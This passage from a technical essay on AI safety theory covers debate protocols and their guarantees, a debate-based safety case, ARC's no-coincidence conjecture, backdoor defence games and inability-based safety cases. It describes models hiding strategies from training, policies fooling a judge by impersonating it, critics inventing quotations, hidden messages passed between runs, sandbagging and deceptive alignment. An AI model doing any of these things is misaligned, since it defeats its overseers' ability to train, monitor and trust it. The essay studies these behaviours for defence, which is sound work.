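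and therefore w < 5ε. An Alice who is wrong more often than this would leave one of the two with a profitable change of strategy, which contradicts the assumption that training reached equilibrium.

The first version of this theorem defined stability using conditional probabilities, but the proof required a limit on how often each subclaim flips overall. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

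The corrected theorem is still very loose. With nine subclaims per round, ρ = 3 and five rounds, R is 1/729. For a guarantee that at most 5% of answers are wrong, ε is 1% and α must be below 0.000014, although the judge's verdict alone can change the payoff by as much as 1. Alice must also be able to answer all her subclaims on all but 14 questions in a million, and her arguments must be stable just as often. The limit on Bob's size is about 10²⁰ times n, ignoring an unknown constant. The complete argument has only 9⁵ = 59,049 steps at the bottom, so at this size the theorem doesn't show that Bob needs less computation than writing out the whole argument. At greater depths it can show this only if ρ² is smaller than q.

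Barnes made a related point when Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the result in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She was impressed by the formalization but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

### A simpler game

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this looseness. In its game, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and they repeat the process on it until a human judges the last subclaim.

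Suppose Alice says that six of nine studies support a false claim. At least two of the six must then be wrong, so Bob has at least a 1/3 chance of picking one of them. In general his chance in each round is at least 1/ρ, so after d rounds a wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy Alice uses. With ρ = 3 and five rounds, that bound is 1/243, so about 730 debates would expose a wrong answer with 95% probability.

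Bob doesn't need to know anything about the subject. The guarantee also covers each individual question, while prover-estimator debate limits only the average error over a set of questions.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it only asks the judge questions, because it would need about ρᵈ of them. For any checker that asks m questions, they construct a second set of human judgments that reverses the final answer, but that the checker would notice with probability at most m/ρᵈ. Within this model, the loss is therefore a limit on debate itself rather than the result of a loose proof.

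In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They use a single AI and instead assume that the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments change. If 10% could change without affecting the answer, one of their protocols needs only on the order of ten human judgments to check an AI limited to polynomial time. Some such condition is unavoidable because an earlier impossibility result covers computations whose answer depends on every judgment, where a checker would have to verify all of them.

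Proposals with and without a second debater now rely on much the same premise, that a good argument doesn't depend on a few human judgments. This is plausible for a review of medical studies but false for a long calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with machine-checkable proofs.

### The debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, built a safety argument for a whole AI system around such a theorem. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Their system is an agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people a week or two, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages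 research, for example by reporting false results.

They define honesty as giving correct answers and make four claims.

**Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.** The company can see when further training stops helping, but training may have stalled at a poor strategy. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying good strategies so that training can't reinforce them. If Bob never raises his best objections, Alice's bad answers keep winning and the training curve looks flat. The company therefore needs evidence that this isn't happening, called an exploration guarantee.

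**Near equilibrium, the agent is wrong at most a fraction ε′ of the time.** Nobody can check this directly, because debate is meant for questions that people can't answer themselves. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an idealized computation they call M (unrelated to the research agent M). M includes every possible argument and counterargument, and a simulated human judge evaluates the end of every branch. Running M would take far too much computation. A single debate follows only one branch, but Buhl and colleagues compare it to a game of Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best. They then need the agent's answers to match those of a slightly altered M, and slightly altered versions of M to usually give true answers.

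**The error rate stays below ε during deployment.** It could rise because the agent will meet unfamiliar tasks, or because the agent may have behaved well only since it was in training. To prevent this, the company keeps running debates on the agent's answers and actions during deployment, and retrains the agent after every k of these.

The claim that an error rate of ε can't cause a disaster holds only in a low-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that serious sabotage would still require more bad actions than the agent can take in one run.

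The third and fourth claims come together in a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the agent does in total than an aligned system would. If the training objective is perfect, the bound is

O(ρk√T),

where T is the number of decisions, k is the number between retrainings and ρ is now the most that one decision can cost. The total grows with √T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the agent keeps learning. Leaving out the constant, if the company retrains every 100 decisions, the average loss is at most 10% of ρ over a million decisions and 1% over a hundred million. Over fewer than 10,000 decisions, the bound says nothing useful.

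If training leaves an error rate of ε′, the bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T), and the average no longer shrinks to zero. The bound also doesn't help if one decision could release the model's weights, since ρ is then enormous. The standard theorems behind such bounds assume convex problems, in which gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor solution, but training a neural network isn't a convex problem.

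The fourth claim also requires more than a low average error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors were independent, 50 in one run would practically never happen. But an agent that saved its errors for particular runs could take 50 bad actions in one run out of five and still average ten per run. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails if the agent can coordinate across runs, which is why the company resets the datacentre between them.

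### The safety case as a reduction

Stated as a cryptographic reduction, the argument is that if the deployed agent gives wrong answers more than a fraction ε of the time, at least one statement in this table is false.

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| Neither debater could gain more than α by changing strategy | Empirical. It needs an exploration guarantee, which nobody knows how to get. Buhl and colleagues left blank the evidence that exploration hacking is the main obstacle |
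| The AI can answer the subclaims in its own arguments | Empirical |
| Those arguments are stable | Left blank |
| The simulated judge makes few systematic errors | Empirical, from tests that Buhl and colleagues propose |
| M gives true answers if the judgments are right | Theoretical arguments, with unanswered objections |
| Retraining corrects new errors quickly enough | A theorem for idealized learners, empirical for neural networks |

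The first three statements imply that the agent's answers nearly always match what the full tree of arguments would give. Buhl and colleagues were still waiting for a theorem establishing this link when they wrote, and the corrected version now supplies it. The step from a low error rate to safety relies on experts' empirical analysis of what the agent could do.

The objections to M are serious. Alice might use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument. Every judge would then see a reasonable claim, even though the whole argument was invalid. Some true statements, such as an experienced researcher's hunch that a project will fail, may also have no supporting argument that a judge can follow.

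Anyone with a successful attack on Alice's encryption scheme could run the reduction to get a working distinguisher. But the prover-estimator theorem implies only that one of the debaters has a better strategy if the agent is wrong too often. The proof can't construct a better strategy for Bob without the true answers.

The game by Li and colleagues comes much closer. Given a wrong answer, the company can run debates until Alice breaks a rule or makes a specific claim that the human judge rejects. In the example with ρ = 3 and five rounds, this would take at most 243 debates on average. Bob's part is only a calculation and a random choice, so ordinary software can play it, and there is no second AI that could hold anything back. If an important answer survives 730 such debates, that is good evidence that it is correct, even if training went badly. But this takes 730 human judgments for one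 answer, so the company would still have to trust its training for the thousands of small decisions the agent makes each day.

### Testing exploration guarantees, stability and human judgment

The theorem makes the exploration guarantee precise by requiring that no change of strategy gain more than α. Anyone with access to the models can try to refute the guarantee. For example, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further. If her reward falls noticeably, training had not reached equilibrium. If it doesn't, Bob may still be holding back, or training may be unable to find the strategy for Bob that the theorem proves to exist. Measuring a change as small as α is also difficult. At α = 0.000014, it would take about fifty million debates even if payoffs typically varied by only 0.1.

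In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that successfully used exploration hacking to resist training, although monitors could detect these simple cases. UK AISI has asked researchers for a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should focus on what AI systems can learn instead of on worst-case computation. Doing so would address the gap between a Bob existing and training being able to find him.

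Stability has become much easier to test since Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for it blank. Bob can now calculate it as a number for each step of an argument and reject unstable arguments, so safety no longer depends on assuming that they are rare. It is still unknown how many useful research questions have stable arguments. A company could find out by collecting arguments from past research projects and calculating ρ for each.

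The assumption of good human input is the least precise of the three. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training and worry about systematic ones, but they don't know how rare those must be. The definition of stability gives a rough answer. If judges are wrong about each final subclaim with probability e, the top answer can be wrong with probability up to ρᵈe, or 243e in the running example. Keeping that below 1% requires e to be below about one in 24,000. This is the worst case, since independent mistakes would mostly cancel out in majority votes. But a dishonest Alice can choose subclaims that the judges tend to get wrong.

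A company could test judges on questions with known answers, but they would have to answer about 73,000 without a mistake to support an error rate that low. Success in mathematics also might not carry over to judging whether an experiment was well designed. Many organizations plan to have AI do safety research under this kind of oversight, and Irving thinks people are too ready to believe that a new safety scheme will succeed.

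The judge in the safety case is usually an AI model that imitates people, which adds the assumption that it judges as they would. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests this assumption may not hold. If an AI judge fails to revise its judgment when a person would, the debaters are trained on verdicts that a person would not give.

### Training with debate

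*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of debate as a training method. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training a critic alongside the model raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap from 72.6%. The steady accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a company that lacks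 the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalizing critiques over a set limit of at most 150 words, and they think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. In a separate experiment, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognize correct solutions. The proofs don't cover this difficulty, since they assume that the judge will assess a simple enough claim correctly.

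Other results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by another team, accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings on coding and reasoning tasks, and made no difference in the other two.

None of these experiments tests the recursive games in the theorems. When researchers did train language models on prover-estimator debate, they found that gradient training did not produce the equilibrium in the theorem, and they concluded that more scale alone would not fix this.

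### Correct answers with hidden aims

An agent that never gives a wrong answer can still choose which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyzed a version of debate in which Alice reports a probability at every step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. She can shift each report slightly without hurting her chance of winning, and the pattern of shifts can carry information unrelated to the question. The amount she can reveal grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for shifts that persist over several rounds reduces that amount but doesn't rule out every hidden message.

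The possibility of hidden messages in the papers weakens the low-stakes argument, which depends on separate runs of the agent being unable to coordinate. The company resets the datacentre but keeps the papers, so a message hidden in accurate results could reach later copies of the agent if they read those papers.

In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael argues that truthfulness would not settle alignment, even though people could ask a truthful AI what to do. A research agent might answer every question correctly and still never mention its most promising idea. Debate would catch this omission only if someone asked whether a better idea existed and one of the debaters could defend the answer in steps that a judge can check.

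## Christiano's reductions and ARC's no-coincidence conjecture

In *The Steering Problem* (2014), Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate four years later, examined the gap between an AI that answers correctly and one that helps. He supposed that researchers had reproduced human abilities such as predicting, planning and answering questions, and asked what anyone could do with them. His example was an AI that runs an academic conference. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a conference good. An AI that imitates past organizers will do no better than they did, and one that maximizes a measure of satisfaction will produce a conference that scores well on that measure, whether or not it is good. A capable person who wants the conference to succeed has none of these problems.

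### Usefulness as a reduction

Christiano asked whether someone could write a program that, given access to human-level abilities, is as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities, whom he called Hugh. The program gets each ability as a black box with a contract. For example, a question-answering box takes a statement and returns a probability, and it counts as Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's.

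He then had to define "useful". Let H be a box that simulates Hugh. A program is at least as useful as Hugh for some goal if there is an efficient way to transform every project that uses H to achieve the goal into a project that uses the program instead. The new project must not take much more time, computation, money or human labor, or have significant extra side effects.

This definition is a reduction, although it transfers success instead of failure. The distinguisher in the encryption proof turned any attack on Alice's scheme into an attack on her generator, whereas the transformation here turns any successful use of Hugh into a successful use of the program. It has to work for every project, including those nobody has thought of. The limit on resources corresponds to tightness, since without it the program could take a century to do what Hugh does in an afternoon. Christiano did not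 quantify "much more", so the definition is less precise than concrete security.

If someone proved that a program met this definition, any failure where Hugh would have succeeded would mean that one of the boxes had violated its contract. But a learning box's contract only requires it to match Hugh on average, so it could match him on nearly every decision and still fail on the one that matters most. In an early progress report, *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano acknowledged that his candidate solutions assumed this would not happen. They required either that training errors be very small or come early, or that no small set of decisions be "make or break".

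He had a candidate solution for each of several kinds of box. The question-answering solution seemed reasonable to him, but it was hard to test and relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. The solution for reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards, was only "superficially plausible". It would have been the most valuable, because a solution that needed only a reinforcement learner would work under almost any other reasonable assumption about what AI can do.

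### Amplification

Christiano's later proposals try to train a helpful system from the start. The first detailed one, ALBA, appeared in 2016 and works roughly like this:

1. A human oversees the training of a weak agent, A₁.
2. The human works with many copies of A₁. This team is slow, but it should be more capable than the human or A₁ alone.
3. The team oversees the training of a faster agent, A₂.
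4. Copies of A₂ join the human to train A₃, and so on.

The argument that the final agent is safe is an induction. The human means well. If an agent means well, so does a team built from it, and if the team means well, so does the agent it trains. In a 2017 proposal for "benign" reinforcement learning, Christiano used that word for an agent that isn't pursuing anything contrary to human interests. He argued that reward learning, robustness and amplification might together be enough to train one. He also described two further kinds of amplification, for reliability and security. Each subproblem has its own main assumption:

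| Subproblem | What a solution must do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Capability amplification | Make a team more capable than its members, and keep it benign | Weaker agents can handle the parts of a hard task |
| Reward learning | Turn the overseer's judgments into a reward for the new agent | The overseer can recognize bad behavior in the agent it trains |
| Robustness | Keep the agent benign on inputs unlike those in training | Training can expose rare bad behavior |
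| Reliability amplification | Make random failures rarer | Copies don't usually fail together |
| Security amplification | Make harmful inputs rarer and harder to find | Agents can work on pieces too small to contain a harmful input |

Reliability needs separate treatment because failure rates can grow from one agent to the next. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of calls, a team makes ten calls to it, and any one failure spoils the team's work. The team may then fail up to 10% of the time. If training copies this failure rate into the next agent, the upper bound for a team that makes ten calls to that agent is 100%.

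Voting can stop the growth. If three copies answer every call and their failures are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of calls, so the team fails about 0.3% of the time, less often than the original agent. But if a tenth of the original failures come from inputs that make every copy fail, the majority is wrong on about 0.12% of calls, and the team fails 1.2% of the time. Security amplification is meant to address such inputs.

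Andrew Yao proved a theorem in cryptography for a similar task. If every efficient attacker fails to invert a function on at least 1% of inputs, then applying the function to many independent inputs at once gives a new function that efficient attackers can almost never invert. The proof can rely on independence because whoever tests the attacker draws the inputs at random. Copies of one trained network share the same weights, so nobody can make their mistakes independent in this way.

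Bad motives raise a harder problem than random errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that a team doesn't automatically inherit its members' alignment. A large group of agents may work out something that no member understands, and the members' good intentions then have little influence over how the group uses it. Christiano had himself noted that failures could be adversarial and correlated across AIs, and that parts of a system might behave badly even if the whole was meant to help.

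Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, makes a similar point about neurons in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). A network of neurons may be able to deceive someone even though a single neuron can't, because deception depends on how the parts interact. ARC looks for ways to analyze a network in pieces that are both simple and unable to coordinate.

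### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's approach depends on the belief that surprising behavior in a network always has an explanation. The belief comes from mathematics. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 3s, but mathematicians expect it, because an excess of 3s would need a reason and there is no sign of one. Timothy Gowers generalized this into the principle that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason.

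ARC formulated a precise version in 2023 for reversible circuits, whose gates never turn two different inputs into the same output. Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that receives C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

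- For every C that has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

Property P is extremely surprising in a circuit with no special structure. Of the 2³ⁿ inputs, 2²ⁿ end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random shuffle, each of these has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. The chance that none does is about

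(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about a thousand of them should produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. This estimate relies on a separate conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are hard to tell from random shuffles.

Some circuits have property P for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, and the advice π could point this out. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P, however complicated, has some feature that short advice can point out to V.

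Advice of this kind is weaker than a proof. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a problem's "yes" answers have short proofs, its "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists think that claim is false. The reduction behind this turns any circuit B that answers yes or no on n bits into a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. The new circuit leaves all three unchanged if B(x) is yes, and flips every bit of z if B(x) is no. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when B(x) is yes, so the new circuit has property P exactly when B never answers yes. If V accepted only circuits with property P, the advice it accepted for the new circuit would be a short proof that B never answers yes.

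The conjecture allows V to make mistakes, and ARC expects some to be unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. There are 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits that end in n zeros. On average one of them produces an output that also ends in n zeros, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has property P. If the only thing to point out about such a circuit is that its first n bits don't change, V will also accept the other 63%, which lack P.

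An accepted explanation shows that property P would not be an outrageous coincidence, but the circuit may still lack P, which is an important limitation for a safety case.

### Could the conjecture be false?

ARC's first version of the conjecture was about circuits that output 1 on every input. It was too easy, because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs without any advice. Many kinds of random circuit also give the same output on every input, so the property wasn't surprising. The current version may have a similar flaw. Neyman thinks it is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. If a clever verifier could meet both conditions without explaining anything, the conjecture would be true but would no longer support ARC's belief in explanations.

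Glauber De Bona tested the conjecture by asking what else it would imply. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, he showed that with one extra assumption, a verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of circuits can be turned into one that makes far fewer mistakes. His method is itself a reduction:

1. Call a circuit a false positive if V accepts it with some advice but it lacks property P. Anyone can confirm a false positive from the advice and one input that breaks P.
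2. Because recognizing circuits without property P is as hard as any problem whose "yes" answers are easy to confirm, there is an efficient translation f. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks property P. Otherwise f(C) has it.
3. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C).
4. If C has property P, so does f(C), and suitable advice makes V accept both.
5. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks property P, and V may reject it.

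The extra assumption, which De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity, is that V rejects f(C) for at least a fixed fraction δ of false positives. Each round then removes at least that fraction of the remaining false positives. If δ is 0.1, cutting the error from 1% to one in a million takes 88 rounds. But each round may raise the bound on the running time to a fixed power. If each round squares it, the exponent doubles 88 times, so the new verifier is efficient only asymptotically.

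De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false and sees the amplified version as a reason to believe it less. Jacob Hilton of ARC finds the amplified version plausible when the computation may grow that fast, so the result hardly changes his mind. A much more efficient amplification would be more damaging to the conjecture. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a small enough error rate means no errors at all, and the existence of a polynomial-time verifier with that error rate would imply NP = coNP.

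Refuting the conjecture would be difficult. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. A critic who exhibits a circuit with property P also usually needs an argument that the circuit has it, and that argument may be the missing explanation. When ARC tried one critic's method for generating small circuits with property P, it was immediately clear why they had it. Neyman has pointed out that someone could still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

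ARC doesn't expect a proof either, and thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics. This makes it a poor assumption by the standard of falsifiability. A particular verifier would be easier to test, because anyone could look for advice that made it accept too many random circuits.

### From circuits to neural networks

*A computational no-coincidence principle* describes ARC's belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in its whole agenda. But the conjecture is about reversible circuits, and ARC wants to explain trained neural networks. Even if the conjecture is true, several further claims have to be true before it can help make an AI system safe:

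1. The advice describes the circuit's structure. The formal statement doesn't require this.
2. Neural networks have similar explanations. ARC regards a trained network's low loss, or error on its training data, as the surprising fact to explain, because a random network would do far worse. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes wide networks for the part that random circuits play in the original.
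3. Somebody can find the explanation at an affordable cost. The conjecture only says that one exists.
4. The explanation helps to predict dangerous behavior on the inputs the system will meet in use.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are too strict for large networks. A proof has to allow for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those irrelevant to the behavior in question, and the worst cases add up until the proved bound is too weak to use. ARC instead wants "heuristic explanations", which assume that parts are unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a connection. New structure can overturn the conclusion of a heuristic explanation, just as a defeater can overturn a claim in a safety case.

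ARC measures such explanations by adding up two kinds of surprise, both in bits. One is how many details of the explanation had to work out for no apparent reason. The other is how surprising the behavior remains once someone has the explanation. ARC's example is a small circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations:

| Explanation | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
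|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, and the last gate is an OR | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The last explanation is also a proof, because a statement or its negation is always true. For a large network, ARC would accept an explanation short of a proof if it leaves little surprise. ARC expects such an explanation to be about as large and unreadable as the network itself, so it hopes to use an algorithm to search for one.

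The practical aim is to estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case, in which a catastrophe requires three independent events that each have a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability just by running the system would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who understood the structure could estimate each event separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results. This would greatly help the company with an agent that makes a million decisions, since it could not run even 3 × 10⁸ tests. But if the events share a hidden cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, so the accuracy of ARC's method depends on how well it searches for hidden structure.

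ARC now works towards a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle. One way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on 1/ε² random inputs, which gives a squared error of about ε² times the variance of the output. The principle is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the average at least as accurately in about the same time.

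The explanation in the first version could have contained the answer, so ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that a network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, but the only available explanation suggests an average output of 0. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would correct the estimate of 0 only for the hundred tested inputs, giving 100/2ⁿ if there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. This restriction would matter if a network had learned to behave well whenever someone was testing it.

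### ARC's progress by 2026

ARC has had the most success with networks that have random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that tracks statistics such as means and correlations from one layer to the next. On wide random networks of a simple type, the method beats sampling when measured by the number of arithmetic operations, though in practice a small fraction of those operations takes up most of its running time. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve such algorithms.

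Random networks are the easiest case because they have no learned structure to explain. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer, but not a full solution. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an explanation has to supply the structure. He thinks continued failure to find good simple examples "will be a huge red flag".

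Other parts of the plan have received less attention. When ARC published the no-coincidence conjecture, it had not worked on it directly for some time. ARC also hopes to use explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason. Winer says that nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly paused. ARC would also need a mathematical definition of good behavior to train towards. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

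Christiano now leads ARC again. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution.

### A security game for backdoors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied hidden misbehavior with a game that is much closer to cryptography. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret trigger. The game concerns a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

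1. The attacker picks a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from the class.
2. The referee draws a trigger x* at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker picks another function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender, who sees the function's complete description, says which pair it received.

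The order of the first three steps matters. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, it could choose an f that already behaved oddly on the trigger and make f* by moving the odd behavior elsewhere. The defender might then have no way to tell f from f*.

A defender with unlimited computing power has a best chance of winning that depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that this chance is 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, or 1/2 if that is larger, so rarer backdoors are, perhaps surprisingly, easier to catch.

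The defender runs the function it received on a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs and learns from the results to predict the answer on the suspicious input. Each batch has at most about a one-in-five chance of containing an input where the attacker changed the function's answer. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and reports a backdoor if the vote differs from the function's own answer. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time.

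A large neural network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of parameters. For a network with a trillion parameters, the theorem would help only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a trillion.

The general method also takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions. Christiano and colleagues' reduction therefore turns any efficient learner into an efficient defender. The converse is false, because they also found classes that are easy to defend but hard to learn.

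If one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated so that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behavior, then no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Researchers have also used reductions to prove limits on filtering. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

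Decision trees have a much faster defence. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose every input is equally likely, trees in the class have at most 1,000 leaves, and the defender reports a backdoor whenever the input reaches a leaf after more than 20 reads. A random input reaches any particular leaf at that depth with probability at most 2⁻²¹, so false alarms occur at most 0.05% of the time.

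If the trigger reaches a leaf after a questions in f and b questions in f*, then f and f* disagree on every input that gives the same answers to those questions, which is at least a fraction 2^(−a−b) of inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁵⁰, a + b must be at least 50. The trigger is random and the attacker chose f without seeing it, so a is almost always at most 20. In that case b is at least 30, and the defender catches the backdoor. The defender needs only the path to the leaf, so it doesn't run the tree on any other input. ARC would like to find mechanistic defences of this kind for neural networks.

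Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates during training and stops when it finds signs that training is over. In this analogy, f would be a fully cooperative model and f* a research agent that sabotages only an occasional experiment. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed because the proofs need a random trigger, while a deceptive model need not choose at random when to stop cooperating. A defence based on learning is also less reassuring when learning produced the deception.

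Unlike the defender in the game, a developer may also have a record of how the model was trained. In the proof that some circuits are indefensible, a defender who knew the secret key that the attacker used to build the original function could easily find the trigger. ARC hopes that the record would help in a similar way, by showing how each structure entered the weights, even if nobody could recover it from the finished network. A company can keep such a record for an agent it trains itself, but usually can't get one for a model it licenses.

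## Writing a safety case as a reduction

Many of the safety arguments that AI developers publish today are inability arguments, in which the developer tests a model on tasks that some dangerous use would require, and the model fails. Like the other published arguments, these don't depend on debate or on explanations of a network's workings. Listing the ways an inability argument could go wrong makes it a reduction only in a trivial sense. With more care, a developer can write the argument so that any harmful use of the model would also show which premise was false.

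### The argument as developers write it now

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the argument for cyberattacks. It has four main steps:

1. List the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm. In one of them, a person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real work, such as exercises in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a computer system.
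3. Find out how well a junior security professional does on these tasks, and use that score as the threshold.
4. Run the tests and show that the model can't lift the non-expert to the threshold.

Each step needs a side-claim, such as the claim that the tasks represent the real work. Another is about elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. A model may score badly because the evaluators didn't try hard enough, or because it is sandbagging, which means failing on purpose. Goemans and colleagues address these two possibilities in separate claims, each with its own evidence. They leave some side-claims unsupported, including the claim that these are the only two ways elicitation can fail.

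Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 makes an inability argument about biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the CB-2 threshold if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, based on automated tests and exercises with people.

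### The same argument as a reduction

Suppose the harm is that a team without one of these rare experts develops a new weapon by using the model in the expert's place. The developer has a set of tests and a threshold of 60%. The threshold and the sums of money below are hypothetical.

| Name | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Any method of using the model that replaces the expert would, after at most $100,000 of adaptation, also produce work worth 60% or more on the tests |
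| Grading | The graders give at least 60% to work that is worth it |
| Elicitation | No method costing $1.1 million or less gets a score of 60% from the tested model |
| Identity | Any method that works on the model people can use would also work on the model the developer tested |
| Budget | No team that attempts this spends more than $1 million on drawing out the model's ability |

If the harm occurs, at least one of these statements is false:

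1. The team had some method of using the model, made up of its prompts, its tools and any further training. By Budget, the method cost at most $1 million.
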